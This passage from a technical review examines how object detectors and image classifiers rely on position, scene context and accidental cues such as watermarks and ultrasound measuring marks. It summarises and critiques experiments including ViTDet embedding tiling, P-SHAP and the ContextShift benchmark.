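- *DETR Doesn't Need Multi-Scale or Locality Design* (2023) adds a term to the attention that depends on where a cell lies relative to the query's box. If the box and the object move together, this term doesn't change.

When queries have fixed starting points, an object's absolute position affects which query detects it. If the queries also learn different class preferences, the detector could treat the same object differently in different places. The giraffe test makes strong preferences unlikely in the original DETR. Liu and colleagues also observed that learned anchor points spread evenly over the image, so the queries aren't concentrated in the centre.

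A two-stage version of Deformable DETR replaces fixed starting points, which reflect the average training image, with ones that follow the objects in the current image. Every cell of the feature map predicts a box, and the highest-scoring boxes become the queries. This raised AP from 45.4 to 46.2. Position can still affect which cells score highest, because the cells still have position encodings.

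*Learnable Fourier Features for Multi-Dimensional Spatial Positional Encoding* (2021) compares four kinds of position encoding in DETR. A learned table of vectors performed worst. Unlike DETR's standard encoding, it did not express position as a fraction of the image size. Learned tables also cause a problem when the image size changes.

### An embedding stretched to the wrong size

Some detectors also use attention in the backbone. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It usually adds to each token a learned vector for its place in the grid, called an absolute position embedding. For larger images, the standard method is to enlarge the grid of position embeddings by interpolation, as one would enlarge a picture.

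*Window Attention Is Bugged* (2023) shows that stretching the position embedding causes problems with window attention, in which each token attends only to the tokens in its own window. In ViTDet, for example, the ViT backbone is first trained on small images of 14 by 14 tokens, with every token attending to all the others. For detection, the images are at least 1,024 pixels wide, and all but four layers switch to windows of 14 by 14 tokens. The layers learned to work with a complete embedding, but each window now gets only a stretched piece of it.

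A one-dimensional version with four tokens, a single number for each place and linear interpolation looks like this:

```
learned on small images:      1   2   3   4
stretched to eight tokens:    1  1.25  1.75  2.25  |  2.75  3.25  3.75  4
tiled:                        1   2   3   4        |  1   2   3   4
```

Tiling fixes the fault by repeating the original embedding in every window. The table shows how tiling affects the large ViTDet's box AP on COCO. The rows differ in which layers also have relative position embeddings, which depend on the offset between two tokens.

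| Layers with relative embeddings | Stretched | Tiled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| None | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| Only the four without windows | 55.1 | 55.8 |

The fault lowered the original ViTDet's score by only 0.2 points, apparently because the relative embeddings compensated for most of it. Tiling made most of those embeddings unnecessary, and the time per image fell from 97 to 68 milliseconds. Hiera, another transformer, has window attention from the start, and its position embedding had learned a pattern that repeats in every window. Stretching the embedding misaligns this pattern with the windows. Correcting this raised the box AP of the large Hiera detector from 55.6 to 56.2.

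The fault is not a shortcut, because the detector did not learn a misleading correlation, but the repair provides some evidence about whether ViTDet relies on absolute position. After tiling, every window has the same embedding, so the embedding encodes a token's place within its window but not the window's place in the frame. If ViTDet had gained much AP from an absolute position prior in that embedding, tiling should have lowered its AP, but it did not. The detector may still get absolute position from padding elsewhere, and a prior that mainly shifts confidence may not show up in AP.

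### How much does a classifier rely on its position embedding?

Because the embedding is a separate input, researchers can measure how much it contributes to a prediction. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, adapted SHAP for this purpose. SHAP estimates each input's contribution by replacing inputs with typical background values and recording how the output changes. A position embedding has no natural background value, since it is the same for every image, so they shuffle its vectors among the tokens. Their measure, Position-SHAP or P-SHAP, is the embedding's share of the total:

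```
P-SHAP = contribution of embedding / (contribution of embedding + contribution of image)
```

P-SHAP was checked on small pictures pasted into the corners of a larger frame. Some classes always appeared in the same corner and others in a random one. P-SHAP was significantly higher for the classes with a fixed corner.

They then trained classifiers on datasets in which position matters to different degrees. In EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, position in the frame should carry no information about the class. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the task is to name the middle digit, so the network needs position to select it. P-SHAP was low for EuroSAT, high for SVHN and in between for three sets of ordinary photographs. Removing the learned absolute embedding improved accuracy on EuroSAT but lowered it somewhat on the photographs and most on SVHN.

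Some position information may still help a network classify satellite images. Accuracy on EuroSAT was 90.7% with the learned absolute embedding and 91.8% when the network could scale that embedding down with a single learned weight. Rotary encoding, which builds position into the attention comparison by rotating the queries and keys, reached 93.4%. The best classifier without an embedding reached 92.4%, but it was also trained on images with objects moved around.

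P-SHAP doesn't separate reliance on absolute position from reliance on the relative positions of patches. Shuffling the position embedding disrupts both, so a network that uses the layout of an object's parts, but not the object's place in the frame, could also have a high value. The P-SHAP results are also for classifiers. A detector needs position to place its boxes, even on satellite images, so a high P-SHAP in a detector would not by itself indicate a shortcut.

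### Centre bias in CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP is a family of models that match images with text. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* tests 17 of them by having each choose which of four descriptions fits a photograph of two objects, such as a pot and a chair. All 17 did worse when one object was off-centre. A large CLIP model from OpenAI fell from 94.2% to 76.7%, and a smaller one from 62.9% to 31.9%. The off-centre photographs include objects under a table or chair, which could be harder to recognise for other reasons. A second test avoided this by pasting single objects of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds, and a gap remained.

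The paper traces the gap to the step that combines the patches into one description of the image. In many CLIP models, a class token collects information from all patches, and in the examples its attention concentrates on the centre. Other tokens still attend to objects near the edge, so the information about them is lost only when the patches are combined. Detectors usually predict boxes from cells, proposals or object queries instead of one summary of the image, so this failure need not affect them.

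Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also depend on position, but they aren't always most accurate at the centre. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) placed each of 10,000 pictures among eight others in a 3 by 3 grid, moved it through all nine cells, and asked models each time whether any picture in the grid matched a caption. LLaVA-v1.6's accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 77.8% depending on the cell, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 80.0% to 84.2%. Assuming the cells are numbered row by row, the centre was the best cell for Gemma 3n and tied for the worst for LLaVA.

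In a separate test, the vision encoder's output matched the caption about equally well wherever the picture was. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* therefore attributes the bias to the language model, in which each image token can attend only to the tokens before it. This is plausible, but an average similarity can hide small differences that later layers amplify. DETR's encoder and decoder don't have this restriction, so the result doesn't apply to DETR.

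### Easier to learn, or only easier to see?

If attention made position shortcuts easier to learn, transformers should lose more than convolutional networks when objects leave their usual place. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested both kinds of classifier. ImageNet's objects are rarely in the corners, so Fatima and colleagues cut them out, filled the holes, and pasted each object back either in the centre or in the top right corner of its own background. The images were 224 pixels wide, and these were the accuracies:

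| Classifier | Object width | Centre | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| ResNet-50, more data augmentation | 56 pixels | 49.1% | 38.5% |
| ViT-Base | 56 pixels | 44.8% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% |
| ResNet-50, more data augmentation | 112 pixels | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| ViT-Base | 112 pixels | 71.3% | 70.5% |

The transformer lost slightly less than the ordinary ResNet at both sizes, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the transformer was pretrained on CLIP's image and text data. The ResNet trained with more data augmentation (random changes to the training images) lost the most, so the training method seems to matter at least as much as the architecture. Position mattered less for larger objects, as expected if a prior matters most when the local evidence is weak.

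There is less evidence from detectors. DETR's zone precision fell more towards the border than GFocal's did, but the two detectors differ in much more than attention. Zheng and colleagues say it is still unknown why detectors differ in this way.

Attention gives a network an easy way to learn a position shortcut, but there is no good evidence that a network with attention learns one more readily than a convolutional network does. Attention does make the use of position easier to study, because researchers can remove, shuffle or scale the position encodings without changing the image. However, the encodings are only one source of position information. DETR without them still placed its boxes accurately enough to reach 32.8 AP, so removing the encodings from a detector doesn't remove all of its information about position.

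## How much does a detector rely on the scene around an object?

To measure how much a detector relies on the scene, researchers have to hide the scene, hide the object, or put the object somewhere else. They can't switch off context as they can a position encoding, because the detector processes the scene and the object from the same image with the same weights.

### Where the detector crops

Context can influence a box only if the detector processes pixels outside that box before classifying it. Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, distinguish three designs:

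- R-CNN crops the image, so the only background its network receives lies between the object's outline and the edges of the box.
- Faster R-CNN crops the feature map. If a cell's receptive field is 200 pixels wide, a cell at the edge of the box contains information from up to 100 pixels beyond it.
- YOLO doesn't crop at all, so each prediction can draw on the full feature map.

The researchers compared small models of each design on a toy task. Each image has four quadrants. The top left shows a pullover or a shirt from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs, and the model has to tell which. The other three are either black or show items from the remaining eight classes, which serve as context.

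In the version with fully correlated context, pullovers always appear with a coat, a dress and a bag, and shirts with a sandal, trousers and an ankle boot. In a weaker version, the companions match the class 75% of the time. For the hardest test, Kayhan and van Gemert trained the models on fully correlated context and then swapped the two sets of companions in the test images. Each model had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer. These are the average accuracies over five training runs:

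| Context | Crops the image | Crops the feature map | No cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black) | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Random | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Matches the class 75% of the time | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Always matches the class | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always matched in training, swapped in the test | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The model that crops the image gives the same result in every row because its input never changes. The other two models relied almost entirely on the companions when these had always indicated the correct class in training. The garment was a less reliable cue, since pullovers and shirts look alike and the garment alone allows an accuracy of only about 88%.

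In this experiment, the cropped feature map can contain very little information from the neighbouring pictures. If the two convolutions alternate with the usual 2 by 2 pooling, the receptive field is ten pixels wide, so only a narrow strip of those pictures affects the crop. This small amount of context still had more influence than the whole garment.

Random companions lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 3.2 points compared with a black background, although they contained no correlation to learn. Context can therefore reduce accuracy even without a shortcut, by mixing irrelevant features into the decision.

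The toy task is closer to classification than to detection, since the garment is always in the same place and there are only two classes. Its context is also a far more reliable cue than any in real photographs. The task shows that cropping the feature map doesn't remove information about the context, but measuring the size of the effect in a real detector would require a separate test.

### Hiding the background or the object

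Kayhan and van Gemert also tested R-CNN, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on COCO photographs. In one test, they blacked out everything outside an object's box and then restored the background step by step. They measured how often the detector named the right class, and were lenient about the box's position.

R-CNN's accuracy didn't depend on the background. Faster R-CNN and YOLO did best, at 90.2% and 87%, with 100 pixels of background on each side of the object. They did somewhat worse with the whole image. About three quarters of the classes did better with some of the background than with all of it.

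The results varied widely by class. Without a background, Faster R-CNN lost 61% on bottles, and YOLO lost more than 65% on baseball gloves, handbags and books. YOLO did slightly better on cats, beds and giraffes when the background was black. Gloves and books are often small and plain, while giraffes are large and distinctive, so this pattern fits the Bayes' rule calculation, in which a prior matters most when the local evidence is weak. Kayhan and van Gemert note that object size matters here but didn't analyse it.

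In the reverse test, the object's box was blacked out and the scene around it was left visible. R-CNN fell to about 1.3%, which is chance for 80 classes. Faster R-CNN stayed well above chance, and YOLO did 4.7% better with the object hidden than with the background hidden.

YOLO still gets some information about a blacked-out object, because the black box shows where the object was, how large it was, and whether it was tall or wide. In a street scene, a small upright rectangle above the road is probably a traffic light, and both detectors could still classify traffic lights without any of their pixels. YOLO even identified televisions 3.5% better with the box blacked out, perhaps because a black rectangle in a living room looks like a television that is switched off. R-CNN didn't get these cues, since it stretches every crop to the same square and receives only black pixels.

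Hiding the background has a similar weakness. A photograph with a blacked-out background is unlike anything in the training set, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the image being unfamiliar rather than from the missing context. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* proposes a metric that divides the drop in accuracy by the statistical distance between two kinds of images. This could make it easier to compare blacking out the background with milder changes.

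The results also don't isolate the effect of cropping. Faster R-CNN and YOLO have different backbones, and Kayhan and van Gemert used different rules to decide whether a box was close enough. The models in the toy task had the same kinds of layers, so that task is better evidence for the conclusion about cropping.

### Hiding the companions

A detector may rely on particular objects in the scene more than on the scene as a whole. Nemes and Jordan (2018) tested this in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* by filling in the outlines of all objects of one COCO class with grey and measuring the AP for every other class. They repeated this for each of the 80 classes with a Faster R-CNN and a YOLOv2.

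For the ten classes that each detector found most reliably, hiding a companion changed little. The main exception was the frisbee, for which Faster R-CNN kept 84% of its AP when the people were grey. Other classes depended heavily on a companion:

| Class | Companion painted grey | AP kept by Faster R-CNN | AP kept by YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard | Person | 35% | 60% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 49% | 22% |
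| Knife | Dining table | 77% | 63% |

For all three classes, hiding the companion hurt detection more than hiding the object. When Nemes and Jordan painted the snowboards grey, Faster R-CNN's AP for snowboards changed by less than 9%. But the grey area still had the shape of a snowboard, and the rider was still standing on it. AP for stop signs stayed at 57.5% of its original value when the signs were plain grey octagons, while AP for zebras, which lost their stripes, fell to zero. A mask that follows an object's outline therefore removes colour and texture but leaves much of the local evidence.

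The knife result could also arise because a grey knife is hard to see against a table painted grey. The percentages for knives are less stable too, because the starting AP was low, at 12 for Faster R-CNN and 4 for YOLOv2.

Both detectors depended on context for mostly the same classes, so Nemes and Jordan conclude that the dependence comes from the dataset, not the detection method. This is a reasonable guess from only two detectors, both convolutional. It agrees with the COCO tests above, where the classes that were affected most were small things that people hold or use.

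### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it at many places in a photograph of a living room, and ran a strong version of Faster R-CNN on each result. In some places the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also changed the detection of other objects, including some that it didn't touch. The detector stopped detecting a cup in some versions and a book in others, and in one it relabelled a chair as a couch.

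An elephant in a living room is an unlikely combination, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new places within the same photograph, and detectors made similar errors. In one image, a detector labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was close to a television.

To see how common these effects are, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each place, they matched the new detections with those on the original image, requiring the same class. The score of a match is the total IoU of the matched boxes divided by the number of boxes, leaving out one detection for the pasted object. If the original image had four detections and the detector loses one while the other three stay exactly the same, the score is 3/4 = 0.75. The table shows the share of places where the score fell below a given value:

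| Score below | All places | No object more than 20% covered | No object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.7 | 31.3% | 8.2% | 4.95% |
| 0.95 | 53.7% | 22.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.99 | 75.6% | 51.3% | 22.4% |

Most of the large changes disappear when the pasted object covers nothing, so occlusion accounts for much of the effect, but it can't explain the changes in the last column. With four detections in the original image, a score below 0.5 means that the detector lost more than two of them or that its output changed in an equally severe way. This happened in 4.5% of the places where no object was covered. The 22.4% at the strictest setting also includes boxes that moved by only a pixel or two.

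Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes:

- The pasted object may partly hide others.
- Cutting and pasting leaves sharp edges that don't occur in photographs.
- Subsampling makes detectors sensitive to small shifts, as Manfredi and Wang later measured.
- The detector may have learned which objects appear together, and an unlikely scene may mislead it.
- Detectors usually delete a box that overlaps a higher-scoring one. If the pasted object makes the higher-scoring box disappear, a box that the detector would have deleted can survive, and this can set off further changes.
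- Features from outside an object mix with its own, which they call feature interference.

They believe that feature interference causes most of the effects, and illustrate it with a partly visible cat that YOLO labeled a zebra. When they set all the pixels outside the detected box to zero, the label stayed "zebra". When they also zeroed the background inside the box, it changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it changed to "dog". The cat's pixels were the same each time, so the surroundings, both inside and outside the box, must have changed the label.

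This intervention is clean, but it was done on only one image. It shows that the detector's output depends on context, but not that the detector learned a rule about context. Random noise isn't typical of dogs, so the last label seems to reflect the same kind of harm that irrelevant features caused in the toy task. To find out whether a detector relies on learned associations, researchers need to compare scenes that fit an object with scenes that don't.

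### Objects in 365 kinds of scene

ContextShift, a benchmark that Zlotnikov and colleagues published in June 2026, makes this comparison for five detectors. One is a Faster R-CNN and one is YOLO26. The other three, Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR, belong to the DETR family. The benchmark starts from 4,952 COCO validation images and changes them in three ways:

- It rotates, shrinks, enlarges or moves an object within its own scene.
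- It replaces the background with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise.
- It pastes the object into photographs from Places365, a dataset of 365 types of scene, leaving out photographs in which a detector finds other objects.

For the photographs from Places365, Zlotnikov and colleagues measure how well an object o fits a scene type p by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

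```
NPMI(o, p) = log2[ P(o,p) / (P(o) · P(p)) ] / −log2 P(o,p)
```

P(o) is the share of images that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show the scene, and P(o,p) is the share with both. Suppose 10% of all images contain a cow, 2% show a pasture, and 1% show a pasture with a cow. If cows and pastures were unrelated, 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of the images would have both. The actual share of 1% is five times as high, so the NPMI is log2(5) / −log2(0.01) = 2.32/6.64 = 0.35. If only 0.1% of the images had both, half as many as expected by chance, the NPMI would be −1/9.97 = −0.10. The scale runs from −1 for things that never occur together to 1 for things that always do. The NPMI of pizza is 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

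Places365 doesn't label the objects in its photographs, so Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these shares by running another detector, YOLO-World, on about 1.8 million of them. This makes the scale partly circular, because if YOLO-World misses cows on beaches, the benchmark will rate beaches as less suitable for cows than they are. The five detectors gave similar scales, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.78, but they could all be missing the same objects in the same scenes.

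The table shows how the number of missed objects and the total number of predictions changed, compared with the original images:

| Change | Misses, mean of five detectors | Range | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotated | +93.5% | +61.9% to +147.0% | −30.2% |
| Object shrunk | +106.2% | +41.4% to +168.1% | −18.9% |
| Object enlarged | −8.5% | −12.3% to −5.4% | +4.6% |
| Object moved | +16.4% | −0.2% to +40.7% | −9.3% |
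| Solid colour | +13.3% | −2.7% to +42.6% | −15.8% |
| Smooth gradient | +19.6% | +6.2% to +51.3% | −17.2% |
| Blurry noise | +32.4% | +10.8% to +67.1% | −27.6% |
| Places365 scenes | +162.3% | +90.2% to +227.1% | −37.9% |

The paper's summary gives −16.4% for moved objects, which is outside the range it states. The five values in the appendix (+8.9%, +20.7%, +40.7%, +12.0% and −0.2%) average +16.4%, so the minus sign is evidently a mistake, and moving an object increased misses on average.

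These percentages are relative to the misses on the original images. A detector that missed 10 of 100 objects would miss about 33 after an increase of 227%. The rows also cover different objects. The last row is limited to images with a single object from one of 30 classes, and these objects are probably easy to detect in the original images. In images with several objects, misses for the pasted object rose by between 23.5% and 71.8%, with an average of 46%.

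Rotating or shrinking an object changes its own appearance, so the first two rows measure much more than the effect of context. Moving the object better isolates the effect of context, and that effect was smaller. The solid-colour images remove the background but keep every marked object, so each object still appears with the other marked objects in its image.

The fall in predictions is weaker evidence that detectors rely on context than the rise in misses. An ordinary COCO background contains things that a detector may report, rightly or wrongly, while the new backgrounds are blank or selected to contain no detectable objects. The detectors should therefore make fewer false detections, and so fewer predictions in total, even if context had no effect on how well they find the object.

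AP changed much less than the number of misses. In the single-object test, YOLO26 kept 93% of its AP on the Places365 scenes, while its misses rose by 158.6%. Retraining it on images altered in these ways reduced its misses, which suggests that the training data cause part of the problem.

### Missing boxes or low scores?

A detector can miss an object because its score falls below the threshold or because it doesn't place a usable box there at all. Zlotnikov and colleagues call a box a candidate if it overlaps the real object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and has a score of at least 0.01, far below the usual threshold of 0.25. They measured how the share of objects with a candidate changed. For objects that had a candidate both before and after the change of scene, they also compared the highest scores. They sorted the results into fifths by NPMI:

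| NPMI of object and scene | Objects with a candidate | Score of the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

This table contains the benchmark's best evidence that detectors rely on the scene. Pasting can itself make an object harder to detect, but objects in every row were pasted. If pasting does about the same damage in all scenes, it can account for a loss of at most 3.6%, the smallest in the table. The rest of the 22.5% loss in the least compatible scenes must then come from the scenes themselves.

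Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an incompatible scene causes misses mainly by preventing the detector from forming a candidate, and that it hardly lowers confidence in the candidates that do form. They found that many objects went from a high score to no candidate, while few received intermediate scores, and that lowering the confidence threshold to 0.01 recovered only part of the lost recall.

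These numbers do not cleanly separate the two causes. If a candidate's score falls from 0.05 to 0.005, it counts as missing, although the detector may still have placed a box there. The score comparison then leaves out this object and the others that the new scene affected most, so the remaining scores would look fairly stable even if low confidence were the main problem. The shortage of intermediate scores is better evidence for the conclusion, because a mild penalty on every object should have produced many of them.

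The pattern also depends on how the background is changed. When it was replaced with blurry noise, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 8.4% and the scores fell by 6.3%. With a solid colour, the drops were 2.8% and 3.0%, so missing candidates and low confidence mattered about equally.

### Why would a fitting scene make detection worse?

In ContextShift, detection is best in scenes where the object appears about as often as chance predicts. It is worse both in scenes that fit the object less well and in scenes that fit it better, so detection does not simply improve as the scene fits the object better.

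The same pattern appears in unaltered photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues used a classifier to assign a scene type to each COCO image and sorted 36,335 object-scene pairs into fifths by NPMI. All five detectors did best in the middle fifth. Compared with that fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth, and the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects. In the most compatible fifth, AP was 6% to 14% lower than in the middle fifth, and the detectors missed 8% to 23% more objects.

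They suggest that detectors learn narrow associations between objects and scenes. A pasted object may have the wrong lighting, scale or position for a familiar scene, whereas in a neutral scene the detector has few expectations to violate. This mismatch could explain the result for pasted objects, but not for the unaltered photographs, where the lighting and scale are real.

Several other explanations are possible, and most of them apply to only one of the two tests:

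| Explanation for worse results in fitting scenes | Pasted objects | Unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lighting, scale or position | Yes | No |
| Faults in the blending | Possibly | No |
| Unusual scenes left after filtering | Yes | No |
| Crowding | Unlikely with a single object | Yes |
| Smaller objects | No, the object stays the same | Yes |
| Wrong scene labels | Hardly | Yes |
| A different mix of classes | Possibly | Yes |

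Crowding and object size are the simplest explanations for the results on the photographs. Books fit a library better than any other scene, but they stand there in long rows, where each one is small and partly hidden by its neighbours. A single book on a bed is easier to detect, even though it fits the scene less well. The scene classifier is another difficulty because it can base its label on the objects themselves. It may label a close-up of a pizza as a pizzeria, wherever the photograph was taken.

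The mix of classes changes with NPMI because common objects can't reach high values. If the 365 scene types are equally common and half of all images contain a person, the highest possible NPMI for a person is log(2)/log(365) = 0.12, even in a scene where people are always present. An object found in 1% of the images could reach 0.78. The most compatible fifth therefore contains more of the rare, specialised objects, which may be harder to detect in any scene.

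The benchmark's filter could affect results for pasted objects. It excludes photographs with detectable objects, which removes few photographs of empty beaches but most photographs of pizzerias. The remaining pizzerias have no visible pizzas, tables or customers, so they may be poor examples of the scenes that a detector learned to associate with pizza.

Faults in the blending seem a less likely explanation. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with five blending settings, from a plain cut-out to heavy smoothing with matched brightness, and the curves kept their shape. An image generator can also avoid cut-out edges by drawing the object into the photograph, as in *Common Inpainted Objects In N Out of Context* (2026), a dataset of COCO images with added objects that either fit the scene or don't. But the object's pixels then differ from scene to scene, so a drop in detection could come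 from how the object was drawn.

A further test by Zlotnikov and colleagues suggests that the decline comes from the scale. When they sorted the scenes by how often the object and the scene occur together, without correcting for how common each is, AP rose steeply and then levelled off, with no clear decline in the most compatible scenes. They attribute this to the coarser scale, which can't separate good fits from very good ones. The same result would also be expected if high NPMI values correspond to unusual combinations of classes and scenes.

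The losses in incompatible scenes are fairly well supported, because they are much larger than those in highly compatible scenes and appear with NPMI, with the simpler measure and in unaltered photographs. Confirming the losses in highly compatible scenes would require a test that compares the same objects across scenes and controls for crowding, size and class.

### How much can context help?

The usual argument for using context is that people depend on it too. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, notes that surroundings help people recognise partly hidden objects, and that a machine can save computation by searching only where an object is likely to be. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) shows a well-known example in which a blurred shape looks like a car in a street. The same shape looks like a pedestrian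 when it is rotated by 90 degrees and placed elsewhere in the scene.

Adding explicit reasoning about context to detectors has often helped less than hoped. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017) collected results from 12 papers that reported average precision (AP) with and without such reasoning. For most Pascal VOC classes, more than half of the methods gained less than 2 AP points, and AP fell for some classes.

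To find out whether the methods or the context were to blame, they calculated how much AP could rise if a detector had perfect information about each object's surroundings. They took a Faster R-CNN's detections on COCO and used the hand-drawn annotations to add one fact to each, such as whether the image contains a person. Then they grouped the detections by confidence and this fact, and ranked the groups by their ratio of true to false detections.

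Suppose the detector has given 100 boxes a score of about 0.6 for "hot dog", and half of them are correct. If 40 of the 50 correct boxes are in images with a person, but only 10 of the 50 wrong ones are, then 80% of the boxes in images with a person are correct, compared with 20% of the rest. Ranking the boxes in images with a person higher raises AP. If people were equally common in images with correct and wrong boxes, knowing whether a person is present wouldn't help rank these boxes, however strongly hot dogs and people are correlated overall.

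Barnea and Ben-Shahar tried many such facts, and pairs of them, for each class. Suitcases and hot dogs were among the classes that could gain the most, at 5.5 and 4.7 points, while cats and zebras could gain only 1.6 and 1.5. For 70% of the classes, the most useful fact was that certain objects were present, regardless of where they were. With SSD on KITTI, a set of road scenes, no class could gain more than 1.8 points.

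Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.75 removed most of the potential gain from context on COCO, because context can't be used to distinguish a good box from a badly placed one. A box around half a hot dog has the same people nearby as a box around the whole hot dog. On KITTI, the best contextual fact distinguished correct boxes from badly placed ones with an accuracy of 54% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 58% to 75% for distinguishing correct boxes from those with the wrong class.

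These bounds show how much extra information about context could improve a detector that already has a large receptive field. If Faster R-CNN already uses the people in an image to detect hot dogs, giving it that information again will help little. A small bound can therefore mean either that context is uninformative or that the detector already uses it. The analysis also covers only relations between marked objects, so it doesn't include background such as the grass under a cow.

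In *Contextual Object Detection with a Few Relevant Neighbors* (2017), Barnea and Ben-Shahar explain why it is harder to learn that a scene makes an object unlikely than that it makes one likely. Their formula combines the detector's own estimate with what the neighbouring objects suggest:

```
P(object | all evidence)  ∝  P(object | its own detection)
                             × P(object | neighbours) / P(object)
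```

The same product for "no object" then scales the two results so that they add up to 1. What matters is how the rate among these neighbours compares with the overall rate, which is usually tiny. Suppose an object occupies 2% of the possible places, and the detector on its own gives a probability of 90%:

| Rate of the object with these neighbours | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 4% | 95% |
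| 2% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 47% |

Doubling the rate adds little to a confident detection. Lowering it from 1% to 0.2% almost halves the probability, so a small error in a very small rate can make the system reject a real object. Estimating the rate to within 0.4 percentage points with 95% certainty takes about 115,000 examples by the cautious bound that Barnea and Ben-Shahar use. Their system ignores context when the result would be this sensitive to the rate.

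The formula shows why modest gains on ordinary test images are compatible with the large losses in ContextShift, though it can't predict how a neural detector will behave. When a detector is already confident, a scene that agrees with the object can help only a little, but one that conflicts with it can do much more harm. In the toy task with shirts and pullovers, perfectly reliable context raised the accuracy of the model that crops the feature map 11.6 points above its score on a black background, while reversing the context lowered it by 86.3 points.

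## Which other accidental cues do networks learn, and does architecture matter?

Networks also learn cues that come from how people made the images, such as a photo agency's watermark, a doctor's measuring marks or the cut edges of a pasted object. These cues can be missing from images from another source. Experiments show that detectors learn to use measuring marks and provide good evidence that they learn to use cut edges. Most of the other evidence comes from classifiers.

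### Tags and watermarks

About a fifth of the horse pictures in the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset carry a tag naming their source. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues noticed the tags while examining a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises local features without a deep network (*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, 2019). Heat maps of the pixels behind the classifier's decisions highlighted the tag in the lower left corner instead of the horse. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

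The output of a pretrained deep network, fine-tuned on the same dataset, hardly changed when they removed the tag. But the network recognised some aeroplanes by the strips added to make a photograph square, which were mostly plain blue for that class. (These strips are part of the input image, unlike the zero padding inside a network.) The two models were trained on the same photographs but learned different accidental cues, so a test for the horse tag alone would have missed the deep network's shortcut.

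A watermark can affect a classifier even when it appears in few training images. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) found an iStockphoto watermark on 53 of the 1,300 ImageNet training images for "granny smith", or 4%. Adding this watermark to test images increased a classifier's false positives for the class but not its false negatives. *Mark My Words* (2023) examines a similar link between Chinese-character watermarks and the class "carton" in commonly used pretrained networks. Many detectors start from such networks, so their backbones may contain features that respond to watermarks, whether or not the detection head uses them.

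### Measuring marks in ultrasound images

When doctors find a nodule in the thyroid, they usually mark its edges on the screen to measure it, and the marks often become a permanent part of the saved image. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, trained a Faster R-CNN on 1,791 such images. They tested it on 668 images without marks, and again on the same images after doctors had added marks. They also trained versions in which they had removed or disturbed the marks. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.3:

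| Training images | Test with marks | Test without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Original marks | 99.5% | 27.5% |
| Marks removed by hand | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| Marks removed by a neural network | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Some marks removed, false ones added | 98.6% | 76.2% |

The two test sets differ only in the marks, so the first row is direct evidence that the detector used them. Without marks, its recall fell from 99.6% to 46.1%. The third row shows that the nodules contained enough local evidence for an mAP of about 90%, but the first detector had learned much less from them.

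These marks are an unusually strong cue because they lie where the nodule touches its bounding box, so a detector can use them to predict the box as well as the class. Sharing weights across positions does not protect a convolutional network from this cue, because the marks move with the nodule and the network can learn the pattern once and apply it everywhere.

A test set from the hospital's archive would have made this detector look almost perfect, but in use it would have to find nodules that no doctor had marked yet. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* describes a liver screening system whose developers removed measuring marks from their images for the same reason.

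The evidence on text and device marks in X-rays is weaker. In *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022), Müller, Jacobs and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays. The classifier's heat maps concentrated on the corners, mostly on text. The researchers had no test images without such marks, so they couldn't measure how much the classifier's accuracy depended on them.

### Edges left by pasting

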